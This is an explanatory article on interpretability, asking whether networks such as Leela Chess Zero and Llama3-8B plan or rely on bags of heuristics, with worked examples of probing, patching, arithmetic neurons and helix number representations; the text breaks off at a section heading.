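# Bags of heuristics or planning: how to explain apparent look-ahead in neural networks

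## What the two explanations say

Some neural networks behave as though they had worked out the consequences of a choice before making it. Whether anything like this happens inside them is a question for interpretability, the study of trained networks' internal computations.

In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn can capture it. The capture is Black's only reply, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. The sacrifice makes sense only because of the mate that follows. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a search program that tries out continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested the network without the search program, giving it one position at a time. It still found the knight move in a single pass from input to output.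 Without search, the network has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

One explanation is that the network plans. It internally represents the knight move, the capture and the mate, rates the result as good, and picks the knight move for that reason. The other explanation is that training has taught it many associations between patterns on the board and good moves, such as a hemmed-in king, a rook with a free path along its rank, or a pawn that a sacrifice can lure away. The network then picks g6 because enough of these associations favour it, without ever working through the line. This is more plausible because this version of Leela learned by imitating the results of searches that an earlier model had run. It may have learned the answers without learning the search procedure. That would be a case of amortised planning, in which a trained network directly produces what a search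 would have found.

The dispute is about a network's activations, the numbers that its parts compute for a given input. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses the term "latent planning" for planning that takes place entirely in the activations. The dispute does not concern plans that a model writes out, such as those in the intermediate steps that many language models print before they answer (a "chain of thought"), which anyone can read.

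### Planning

In the demanding sense, planning requires a system to represent possible actions, predict their consequences, evaluate those consequences, and choose an action based on that evaluation. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) use a similar definition for a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. Older definitions also required an explicit world model, supplied by the designers, to make the predictions. Bush and colleagues accept any method of prediction. The system still needs some sort of transition model, which represents which state follows from which action.

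An invented game, small enough to check by hand, illustrates this. There are two doors, left and right, with different colours chosen from red, blue, green and yellow. Each door hides one to nine coins, and the two numbers always differ. A network reads a line such as "left red, right blue, red 3, blue 5" and answers "left" or "right". The correct answer here is "right", because the blue door hides more coins.

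A planner would find the three coins that belong to the left door and the five that belong to the right, compare the two numbers, and go right. If it handles green and yellow doors with the same parts, it is a unified planner, meaning that one mechanism serves many situations.

Some researchers define planning more loosely. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a language model as planning when it encodes a word that it has yet to write and this encoding influences the words in between. The model doesn't have to consider a second candidate or evaluate any. This is better called "look-ahead", which means internally using information about future states or moves to choose the present output. In the door game, a network would have look-ahead if it worked out that five coins lie behind the right door and went right because five is usually a good number, without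 considering the left door. Similarly, Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that their chess study followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several.

The claim that a network represents future moves at all is weaker still. Activations can contain information about a later move without that information affecting anything. Ma and Rui therefore distinguish between representations from which an observer can decode the future word and places where the model makes causal use of it. A defender of the heuristics explanation can accept that Leela represents the rook's arrival on h4 while denying that the network compares this move with alternatives.

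### A bag of heuristics

In this debate, a heuristic is a learned rule that responds to a limited pattern in the input and raises or lowers certain outputs, but is not right in every case. The phrase "bag of heuristics" implies that each rule is narrow, that the rules work without using one another's results, and that their effects add up with no procedure common to all cases. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe language models doing arithmetic this way in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. Each rule slightly raises the score of the correct answer, and an unordered combination of many rules makes that answer score highest.

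Here is a small bag of heuristics for the door game, applied to two lines that both have red on the left and blue on the right. Its answer is the output with the higher total.

| Rule | red 3, blue 5 | red 3, blue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red on the left hides four coins or fewer | left −1 | left −1 |
| Blue on the right hides five coins or more | right +1 | no effect |
| Blue on the right hides four coins or fewer | no effect | right −1 |
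| Blue is on the right | right +0.2 | right +0.2 |
| Total | left −1, right +1.2 | left −1, right −0.8 |

The bag's answer is "right" both times, but the second answer is incorrect because three coins are better than two. Adding rules with finer thresholds would fix this mistake. With enough such rules, the bag would answer every line correctly, and an observer who saw only the answers could not tell it from a planner.

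The explanation is deflationary because it accounts for all of the network's performance without attributing a plan or a represented goal to the network. Training produced the rules in the table by rewarding the network for getting more coins, but none of the rules represents that goal.

The heuristics explanation also differs from plain memorisation. The door game has 864 possible lines (twelve ordered pairs of colours times 72 ordered pairs of unequal numbers), and a memorising network would store a separate answer for each. The first rule in the table covers 96 of those lines, including any absent from training. Success on new inputs is therefore evidence against memorisation but not against heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues place their models between the two poles because the models have memorised rules rather than individual answers.

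### Where the contrast comes from

The contrast goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. Behaviour alone therefore does not show whether a system is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it runs no search, because its designer did the searching for a good shape. When training produces a network that does search, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimiser. The alternative it considers is a "network of highly-tuned heuristics".

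They also give an argument about when to expect search. Suppose training can spend P units of effort on a task with N different situations. Let x be the effort that the finished network itself puts into each choice, and f(x) the cost to training of finding a network able to do so. The total effort that benefits each situation is then

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and finding a network with x = 10 uses 500 of it. With ten situations, pure tuning gives each one 100 units and the searching network gives 50 + 10 = 60, so tuning does better. With a hundred situations, tuning gives each one 10 units and the searching network gives 5 + 10 = 15, so search does better. By this argument, training on diverse tasks favours search.

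Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it assumes that every situation requires a completely distinct policy. A rule that serves 96 lines out of 864 breaks that assumption, because tuning it once helps in all 96. The argument is therefore stronger against memorisation than against heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues also expect a penalty on computing time to favour rules worked out in advance, and a network with a fixed number of layers can take only a limited number of steps for each choice. Even so, they thought it plausible that a plain network would have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well.

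The phrase "bag of heuristics" got its present use in 2024, from the arithmetic study by Nikankin and colleagues and from concurrent work on a network that predicts legal moves in Othello. Neither task calls for planning, because adding two numbers doesn't involve future events and a legal move need not be a good one. Both studies address whether a network uses one general procedure or many local rules, but applying their answer to a network that sacrifices a knight in chess requires a further argument.

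### How a transformer passes information along

Most of the networks in this debate are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and the 64 squares of the board in Leela. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises this list step by step. Each layer does two things. Its attention part brings in information from other tokens' positions, and its feed-forward part then works on each position separately. As *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) sets out, both results are additions to what is already there:

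new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output.

The running total is called the "residual stream". *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that it is the only channel through which a transformer's components can pass results across layers and positions. In the door game, attention might carry the 3 and the 5 from their places in the line to the final position, where the model must produce the answer. The feed-forward parts of later layers could then work on both numbers.

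A neuron is a single unit in a layer, with one activation at each position. Nikankin and colleagues write the output of the feed-forward part as a sum over neurons, where each neuron contributes its activation times a fixed list of numbers learned in training. The activation depends on the input, and the list determines which outputs go up or down. For example, a neuron might have activation 1 when red is on the left and hides four coins or fewer, and 0 otherwise. If its list lowers the score of "left" by one, the neuron implements the first rule in the table above.

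A transformer adds up the outputs of its layers, which suits a bag of heuristics, where many small contributions are added together. This is weak evidence for heuristics, because a planner built as a transformer would use the same sums. Neurons in late layers take the results of earlier layers as input, so the additions can also carry out a procedure in several steps. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to measure the activations and intervene on them.

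### Probing, ablation and patching

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from activations. Probes are usually linear, which means they score each possible answer with a weighted sum of the activations and pick the answer with the highest score. For the door game, a researcher would record the activations at the final position for many lines, train a probe to predict the number of coins behind the left door, and test it on new lines. The probe might be solving the task by itself. Bush and colleagues guard against this by training comparison probes on the raw input and checking that probes on the activations do much better.

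A probe cannot show that a network uses the information the probe finds. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* by constructing a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. In the door network, attention might copy the 3 to the final position along with the colour without any later layer using the 3.

Ablation removes a part's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for a neuron. In the "red 3, blue 5" example, setting the imagined neuron to zero raises the score of "left" from −1 to 0, but "right" still leads with 1.2, so the answer stays the same. The neuron's average would be one ninth, because it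 is active on 96 of 864 lines. The other rules were enough to produce the answer without the neuron, so a researcher who looked only at the answer would miss the neuron's effect. Researchers also propose a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that is supposed to carry out the task, and ablate everything else. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full network's performance that remains.

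Ablation is blunt, because it wipes out everything that a part carries. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from a run on another input, and so lets the researcher choose what changes. For the door game the procedure would be:

1. Choose two lines that differ in one respect, such as "left red, right blue, red 9, blue 5" and the same line with red 3.
2. Run the network on the line with red 9 and save its activations.
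3. Run it on the line with red 3, but overwrite the activation at one place with the saved one.
4. See whether the answer turns from "right" to "left", and repeat for other places.

A place where the answer changes carries information about the number behind the red door. Both lines have the same colours, so comparing them doesn't reveal the parts that deal only with colour. Finding those parts would require a different pair of lines.

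The direction of the patch also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two tests. Patching activations from an altered input into a normal run tests whether a location is necessary for the behaviour, while patching normal activations into an altered run tests whether that location is sufficient to restore it. Suppose two attention heads (units that each do part of a layer's attention work) both bring the 3 to the final position, and either copy is enough. Corrupting one head would leave the behaviour intact, and a researcher who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that the head plays no part.

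An interchange intervention is activation patching used to test whether the output changes exactly as a stated hypothesis predicts. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers, hypothesizing that it first adds the first two and stores their sum at a certain place. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network answers 6. If the researcher overwrites that place with its content from a run on (4, 5, 6), the answer should become 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The test is strong because the researcher makes this prediction in advance. Usage varies, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms.

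The door game shows why. The hypothesis this time is that one place in the network holds the number of coins behind the left door, whatever the door's colour. The base line is again "left red, right blue, red 3, blue 5", with the answer "right". If the researcher patches in the place's value from a run on "left green, right yellow, green 8, yellow 2", the answer should change to "left", because 8 is more than 5. A patch from the same line with green 4 in place of green 8 should leave the answer at "right", because 4 is less than 5, even though the network answers "left" to that line itself, where 4 is more than 2. If the place held only the verdict "go left", both patches would change the answer. If the researcher had picked the neuron for red doors by mistake, neither patch would change it, because a green door sets that neuron to 0, which raises the score of "left" from −1 to 0, still below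 1.2.

Strictly speaking, Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to match the output for every pair of inputs. The door game has 746,496 such pairs, and a computer could run them all. Nobody can test every pair of chess positions or lines of verse, so a researcher has to choose which pairs to test, and the result applies only to inputs like those.

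## Switching off neurons in language models doing arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good test of whether many narrow rules can together look like a general procedure, though it is not planning. Someone who has learned column addition uses one procedure for every pair of numbers, and a language model that gets 97% of its additions right appears to do the same.

In an arithmetic study published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly with Llama3-8B, an open language model from Meta, and gave it no extra training in arithmetic. Each prompt is a number, an operator, a second number and an equals sign, with both numbers between 0 and 300, and the model has to produce the answer as its next token. It gets 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions (with answers rounded down to a whole number). In the running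 example, the model correctly completes "226 − 68 =" with 158.

### From the whole model to 200 neurons a layer

The first step was to find out which parts of the model matter. On prompts such as "226 − 68 =", the researchers patched one attention head or one feed-forward part at a time with its activation from an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the part matters, the probability of 158 should fall and the probability of 38 should rise. Their measure of the effect averages the two relative changes:

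E = ½ × [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ],

where P is a probability before the patch and P\* the same probability after it. Suppose a patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.02. Both fractions then equal 1, and so does E.

Most of the feed-forward parts mattered, but very few attention heads did. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, and multiplication needs twenty. Separate heads copy the first number, the second number and the operator to the final position, and the feed-forward parts from layer 16 onwards then process them. Consistent with this, probes could read the correct answer accurately only at the final position and only from layer 16 on.

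To check this circuit, Nikankin and colleagues set everything outside it to its average activation. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96 on average across the four operators, which doesn't mean that the circuit alone gets 96% of the answers right. The underlying measure is the correct answer's score divided by the highest score of any token. This ratio is 1 if the correct answer wins and less than 1 if another token beats it. If c is the ratio for the circuit and c₀ the ratio when every part is at its average, then

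faithfulness = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀).

For example, if c₀ = 0.5 and c = 0.98, faithfulness is 0.96, but the circuit gives a wrong answer because another token scores slightly higher than the correct one. The reported faithfulness shows that the correct answer stays at or near the top, but not how often it ranks first.

The researchers next patched single neurons in the later layers. Only a few had a large effect, and keeping the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the layer, was enough for high faithfulness. Over 16 layers, this is 3,200 neurons for each operator. Roughly 45% of each operator's important neurons are unique to it, so the researchers treat each of the four operators as having a separate circuit.

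### What the neurons respond to

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers to see which prompts activate it. They also converted its output weights into token scores to see which answers it promotes. The table shows one Llama3-8B neuron for each of four types of rule.

| Type | Neuron | Fires when | Answers it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | layer 24, no. 12439 | a subtraction has a result between 150 and 180 | 150 to 180 |
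| Remainder | layer 29, no. 1647 | a subtraction has a result divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576 and others |
| Digit pattern | layer 31, no. 2919 | an addition has a result with 6 as its tens digit | 164, 163, 464, 363 and others |
| Identical operands | layer 30, no. 8806 | a subtraction has the same number twice | 0 |

A fifth type, found only in division, promotes a small set of unrelated results. Range, remainder and digit-pattern rules can also apply to one of the two numbers in the prompt instead of the result. Neurons that follow rules about a prompt number often promote no sensible answer. For example, one in layer 16 fires in additions with small numbers but most strongly promotes 922, 169 and 322. The study calls such neurons "indirect heuristics" and suggests that later layers use their output.

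None of these rules could produce 158 alone, but a few of them together could. Suppose one neuron adds a point to results between 150 and 180, a second adds a point to results ending in 8, and a third adds a point to results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 gets three points, while numbers such as 161, 168 and 178 get two. The range neuron is real and the other two are invented, though both belong to types that the researchers found. A suitable set of remainder rules could amount to an exact algorithm, which makes the contrast between algorithms and heuristics less clear.

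The researchers classified all 3,200 neurons by comparing each one with a long list of possible rules. One such rule is "the result lies between 150 and 180", which 4,216 subtractions with numbers up to 300 satisfy. To test a neuron against this rule, they took the 4,216 subtractions on which it acts most strongly and counted how many satisfy the rule. If at least 60% did, the neuron got that label. A neuron can have several labels. By this test, 91% of the important neurons for each operator implement at least one heuristic.

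That percentage depends heavily on the list of rules. Nikankin and colleagues drew it up by looking at activation plots, and it includes many overlapping ranges and eleven divisors, so a neuron has many chances to match something. The 60% threshold is also lenient, since up to two in five of a neuron's strongest prompts can break the rule it supposedly implements. *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same matching method to 320 neurons that matter for addition in the same model, using only rules about a single digit of the result, and could label 66 of them, about a fifth. The shorter list probably explains much of the difference, so this doesn't refute the 91%, but it does suggest that the figure reflects the choice of categories as much as the neurons. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers tend to impose human abstractions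 on models.

### Removing neurons by type and by prompt

The labels come from correlations, so the researchers tested them with two ablation experiments. In the first, they set all the neurons for one heuristic at a time, such as "the first number is even", to zero. They tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that don't, all of which it had previously answered correctly. On the prompts that fit, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from a starting level of 95%. For most heuristics, accuracy fell less on the other prompts.

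The model still answered about two thirds of the affected prompts correctly. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons fail to fire on prompts that their rule should cover, and each prompt activates several kinds of rule, so the others can still produce the answer.

In the second experiment, the researchers chose which neurons to switch off based on the prompt. For "226 − 68 =", they listed the heuristics that apply to 226, 68 and the answer, 158, and switched off the neurons that best matched those heuristics. As a control, they switched off the same number of neurons, drawn at random from those matching heuristics that don't apply. Accuracy fell much more when they switched off the neurons for the relevant heuristics. This was true of all four models, and the effect was stronger in the two Llama models than in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which are older and weaker.

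Du and colleagues cut Llama3-8B's accuracy on addition from 92.0% to 0.3% by setting only 320 selected neurons to zero, while removing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1%. They also tried to make the model give particular wrong answers. For example, to change its answer to "120 + 16 =" from 136 to 137, they set the 50 most important neurons for a final 6 to zero and moved the 50 most important neurons for a final 7 to their usual level on sums that end in 7. Across all pairs of digits, this method changed the last digit as intended in 81.4% of cases and the tens digit in 68.1%.

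This is better evidence than a fall in accuracy. Damage to almost any necessary part can make a model fail, but a predicted change from one digit to another requires the neurons to carry information specific to that digit. However, changing a final 0 to a 2 worked in 95.2% of cases, while changing it to a 4 worked in only 29.9%. Du and colleagues suspect that this difference is related to how the model represents numbers in general, which a collection of separate digit rules would not explain.

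### Errors and training history

A bag of heuristics should sometimes fail, and the pattern of failures can be informative. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for Llama3-8B's mistakes. The model might have too few heuristics for some prompts, or it might have enough but they promote the correct answer too weakly. They compared 50 prompts the model had answered correctly with 50 it had got wrong.

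The prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, which counts against the first explanation. The second explanation has slightly more support, because all the heuristic neurons together raised the correct answer's score a little more on the prompts that the model got right.

A slight difference between two groups of 50 is weak evidence, and the measure ignores support for competing answers. A model could get 226 − 68 wrong because its rules strongly promote 168, even if they promote 158 as much as usual. Mistakes alone also don't rule out an algorithm, since a network might implement one imprecisely. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes arithmetic in language models as the noisy rounding of a continuous quantity that tracks carrying, and says the underlying mechanism is still debated.

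The researchers also tested whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism during training. They used Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from many stages of training, and examined it every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to the end at step 143,000. The final heuristic neurons appeared gradually. On average across checkpoints, the neurons that would remain at the end accounted for 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed at that point. Switching off 25 matching neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so the researchers found no sign of a second mechanism that could do the arithmetic without them.

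However, Pythia-6.9B is a poor model for this purpose. At the end of training, it gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. It gets 75% of divisions right, but half of the division prompts have the answer 0. The experiment shows that a model that is bad at arithmetic relied on these neurons from the time it could do any arithmetic at all. It provides little evidence about whether a model as accurate as Llama3-8B went through the same stages or later acquired a more general method.

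Selecting only correct answers creates a related problem throughout this research. Nikankin and colleagues located their circuits using prompts that the model completes correctly. This keeps out noise, but it also means that their list of neurons contains only those that support correct answers. Other neurons may cause the model's wrong answers, and the failure analysis can't detect them because it counts only neurons on the list.

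### The same sums in words and code

If each rule is tied to one kind of context, the model might use different neurons for "226 − 68 =" and for a story about someone who has 226 cookies and gives away 68. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in Llama3-8B and two smaller Llama models. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, identified the important late-layer neurons separately for each format, and selected the neurons that were important in all three.

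The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer and shrank as the lists got longer, so the most important neurons are the most widely shared. The researchers then kept only the shared neurons in the late feed-forward layers and set the others to their average values. With roughly 100 to 500 neurons a layer, faithfulness for addition and subtraction came close to that of the full model, while multiplication and division needed more neurons. This test left attention and the earlier layers intact, so the shared neurons are sufficient only for the last part of the computation. In a second test, the researchers removed only the shared neurons, and faithfulness fell quickly. Removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

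The third experiment used calculations that the model gets right in one format and wrong in another. Suppose it solves the cookie story but fails on the same calculation in symbols. The researchers copied the shared neurons' activations at the final position from the successful run into the failed one. They describe three versions:

- In the matched transfer, both runs involve the same two numbers.
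- In the mismatched transfer, the activations come from a run with different numbers.
- In the random transfer, the researchers copy an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

The matched transfer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions when it used about 50 neurons per layer, and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. It corrected about 90% of the failed divisions when the activations came from word problems, but the results were less stable when the activations came from code. The random transfer corrected almost nothing.

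Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one. But the matched transfer copies late activations from a run that is about to answer 158, so those activations may already contain the answer. They may instead contain something less specific, such as a signal to complete a calculation, which lets the failing run complete its own. The mismatched transfer could distinguish these possibilities. If the donor run is about to answer 70, transferring the answer should change the failed run's output to 70, while transferring a general signal should change it to 158. The written results compare the matched transfer only with the random one and give no number for the mismatched one.

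The original fault may also lie earlier, in the parts that bring the numbers to the final position. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) cut Llama3-8B down to a very sparse set of connections. In this reduced model, no token receives specific information from the others for about the first half of the layers. The final position then collects the numbers in two layers, and the remaining layers compute the answer there without further input from other tokens. The reduced model reproduced 85% of the full model's correct additions in symbols, and all of them when the prompt began "The sum of". It reproduced only 0.5% on word problems and 0.1% on Python code, although the full model answers nearly all of both correctly. Word problems and code therefore require connections that a bare sum doesn't, even if the same neurons produce the answer afterwards.

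This reuse is evidence against rules tied to a particular wording, but it doesn't weaken the heuristics explanation if "context" means the numbers involved. A neuron that fires for results between 150 and 180 is just as narrow if it also fires for stories and code, because its rule is about numbers. Similarly, translating every line of the door game into French would not make the rule about red doors apply to green ones. Naganna and colleagues changed the format but kept the numbers the same, so they did not test whether the model uses the same parts for different numbers, as a general adding mechanism would have to.

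The neurons' roles were also less stable than their importance. Naganna and colleagues used the original study's method to label the shared neurons, then checked whether the labels agreed across formats. On average, 30.6% of the neurons got exactly the same family of labels in all three formats. The share was highest for addition (53.9%) and lowest for multiplication (20.1%). Partial overlap was much higher, and all of these figures were well above chance. A typical shared neuron therefore appears to have related, but often not identical, roles across formats.

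All these studies used models that treat a number such as 226 as a single token. Column subtraction needs separate digits, so these models may have been unlikely to learn it. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that process numbers digit by digit might give a different result, and Mamidanna and colleagues name Qwen and Gemma as two such families. The Llama studies agree with each other, but they all share the single-token restriction, so their agreement doesn't show whether digit-by-digit models would give the same result.

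### Neurons that matter and neurons that work independently

The ablations show that the neurons matter for arithmetic. The claim that they form a bag of heuristics is stronger, because it requires each rule to operate without the others' results. A general algorithm could produce much the same pattern of errors when neurons are removed. Column subtraction, for instance, includes a borrowing step, which 226 − 68 needs and 228 − 16 doesn't. If a network had neurons for that step, removing them would cause errors in the first calculation but not the second, just as if they implemented a narrow heuristic.

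The second ablation experiment has a further weakness. For rules about the result, the matching procedure scores a neuron by how much it promotes the correct answer on each prompt. The researchers then remove the highest-scoring neurons and find that the model gives the correct answer less often, which would happen whatever caused those neurons to activate. The comparison group was also made up of randomly chosen neurons rather than the best-matching ones for other rules, so some of the difference may reflect how strong the neurons are in general.

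Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three ways in which parts of a network can combine. In an AND gate, the effect requires every part. In an OR gate, any one part is enough. In an ADDER gate, each part contributes its own share, which is how a bag of heuristics should behave. Suppose two neurons, A and B, together add three points to the score of 158. The loss from removing them would then be:

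| Combination | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| ADDER (A gives 1, B gives 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Removing both neurons gives the same result in every row, so an experiment that only measures the damage from removing a whole group can't distinguish the three cases. Removing one neuron at a time doesn't reveal the backup in the OR case. To support independence, a researcher would have to remove neurons both singly and in combination, then check whether the individual losses in score, not just in accuracy, sum to the combined loss. Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons by type and by prompt but did not report such a comparison.

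The study's own account also includes some dependence between neurons. Neurons in the first layer respond to simple properties of a single number, such as whether it is greater than 100 or ends in 8, and the study suggests that later neurons build on these. The indirect heuristics pass information on in the same way. This is compatible with many narrow rules, but some rules have to run before others, so they are not strictly an unordered collection.

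The labels also don't explain how the model computes a rule's condition. The result, 158, is not in the prompt. A neuron could detect roughly whether the result lies between 150 and 180 from a weighted sum of the two numbers, but a neuron that fires when the result ends in 8 needs something closer to a subtraction of the last digits. About four fifths of the labels that Naganna and colleagues count for addition in symbols concern the result. Calling these neurons heuristics describes which answers they promote, but doesn't explain how the model computes the property of the result that makes them fire. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) attributes this computation to separate circuits for each digit. Others attribute it to numbers arranged along a helix, which *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) counts as evidence for an algorithm.

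## Swapping number representations in the same models

Several groups have investigated how a model computes the properties that its neurons respond to by replacing the representation of a number, or of one of its digits, and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. They used the same models as the heuristics study, or closely related ones, but they describe something much more orderly than a bag of rules.

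### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J gets 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. The researchers first recorded GPT-J's activations for single numbers. Part of the activation changes roughly linearly with the number. Other parts repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10, so the activations for 36, 46 and 56 are partly alike. They also included a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10.

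A curve that circles while it climbs is a helix. The proposed formula combines one straight line with four circles:

activation for a = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

The bracket contains nine numbers that depend on a. C is a fixed table of weights, fitted to the recorded activations, that turns these nine numbers into the model's full list of 4,096. For a = 36, the terms are:

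- The first term is 36 itself and gives the size of the number.
- On the circle with period 2, every even number sits at 0° and every odd number at 180°. The cosine and sine for 36 are therefore 1 and 0.
- On the circle with period 5, 36 sits a fifth of the way round, at 72°, because it leaves a remainder of 1. The values are 0.31 and 0.95.
- On the circle with period 10, its last digit puts it six tenths of the way round, at 216°. The values are −0.81 and −0.59.
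- On the circle with period 100, it sits at 129.6°, and the values are −0.64 and 0.77.

The large circle and the line give a number's rough size, while the small circles separate neighbouring numbers. For example, 36 and 37 are 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100 but 36° apart on the circle with period 10. A line alone would not be precise enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one to GPT-J's activations almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). Yet adding numbers by their positions on this line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums up to 100, whereas GPT-J gets more than 80% right.

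A formula can fit activations that the model never uses, so the researchers tested it by patching. Suppose the model is working on "12 + 59 =" and the researcher overwrites the activation at 12 with the one from "36 + 59 =". If this activation carries the number, the score of 95 should rise. Kantamneni and Tegmark averaged the rise over 100 pairs of prompts. They then repeated the test with simplified versions of the activation:

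| What they patched in | Rise in the correct answer's score |
|---|---|
| Full activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

Principal components are the directions in which the activations vary most, and finding them requires no assumption about how the model represents numbers. Each figure comes from the layer where that version worked best. The helix kept 86% of the full effect with nine values in place of 4,096. When the researchers fitted it to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest, it still beat the principal components. When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, it had no useful effect.

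This result is hard to explain if each neuron detects particular numbers by its own cue, because a nine-number summary would lose most of those cues. GPT-J seems to have a common format for the numbers from 0 to 99, at least for addition. This format is only part of the representation, since the principal components did better than the helix on three of five other tasks. In multiplication by 1.5, for example, the principal components scored 6.65 and the helix 5.16.

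The periodic patterns would be much weaker evidence without the patching. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that such patterns occur in language models generally, while a geometry that lets a linear probe separate classes of numbers appears only with some choices of data, architecture, tokenizer and training method. We therefore can't tell from the patterns alone which procedure a model uses to add.

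### Turning the clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating these circles, a procedure called "Clock" that researchers first described in small networks. In GPT-J it has four steps:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's own position in the prompt.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the final position.
3. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum.
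4. The feed-forward parts of layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, read the sum's helix and raise the score of the answer.

For 36 + 59, the third step amounts to adding angles:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Total, after removing full turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° |

The last column gives the position of 95 on each circle. Carrying requires no separate step, because the rotation on the largest circle already includes it. Identifying sums from 100 to 198 also requires the straight line, since 95 and 195 have the same position on all four circles.

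The evidence for the last two steps comes from the final position. In some layers, the nine-number helix for the sum reproduced the effect of the activations at that position better than 27 principal components did. The feed-forward blocks up to layer 18 affected the answer mainly through later parts of the model, while those from layer 19 on affected it more directly.

The researchers also kept just 4,587 individual neurons, about 1% of GPT-J's total, and set the others to their averages. The model still got 80% of the prompts right. They then modelled each kept neuron's input (the weighted sum that determines its activation) as a mix of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b, using the same four periods. Replacing the real inputs with the modelled ones preserved about 75% of the performance. This supports the helix, but the formula has 27 adjustable values per neuron, so it might also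 fit a neuron that follows a simple digit or range rule.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out how GPT-J carries out the third step. They suspect that it uses trigonometric identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

On the circle with period 10, x is 216° and y is 324°, so the right-hand side is (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), which rounds to −1, the correct cosine for a number ending in 5. But GPT-J's feed-forward layers have no operation that multiplies two activations, so many neurons together would have to approximate these products. The researchers could not isolate this computation.

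They also allow that a model may use Clock alongside other methods. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they think Llama3.1-8B probably uses a modified procedure. Their detailed evidence comes from another model, which gets a fifth of its additions wrong, while the heuristics study mainly used the much more accurate Llama3-8B.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) narrows this gap. It examined how Llama-3.1-8B adds hours, days and months. The model first computes an ordinary base-10 sum with periodic features, then converts the sum to the 24-hour, 7-day or 12-month cycle. For the month five months after October, it would compute 10 + 5 = 15 and convert 15 to March. The study also isolated 28 neurons that write to the periodic features. The model uses the same addition mechanism for all three cycles, although the evidence covers only these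 cycles and one model.

### Replacing one digit

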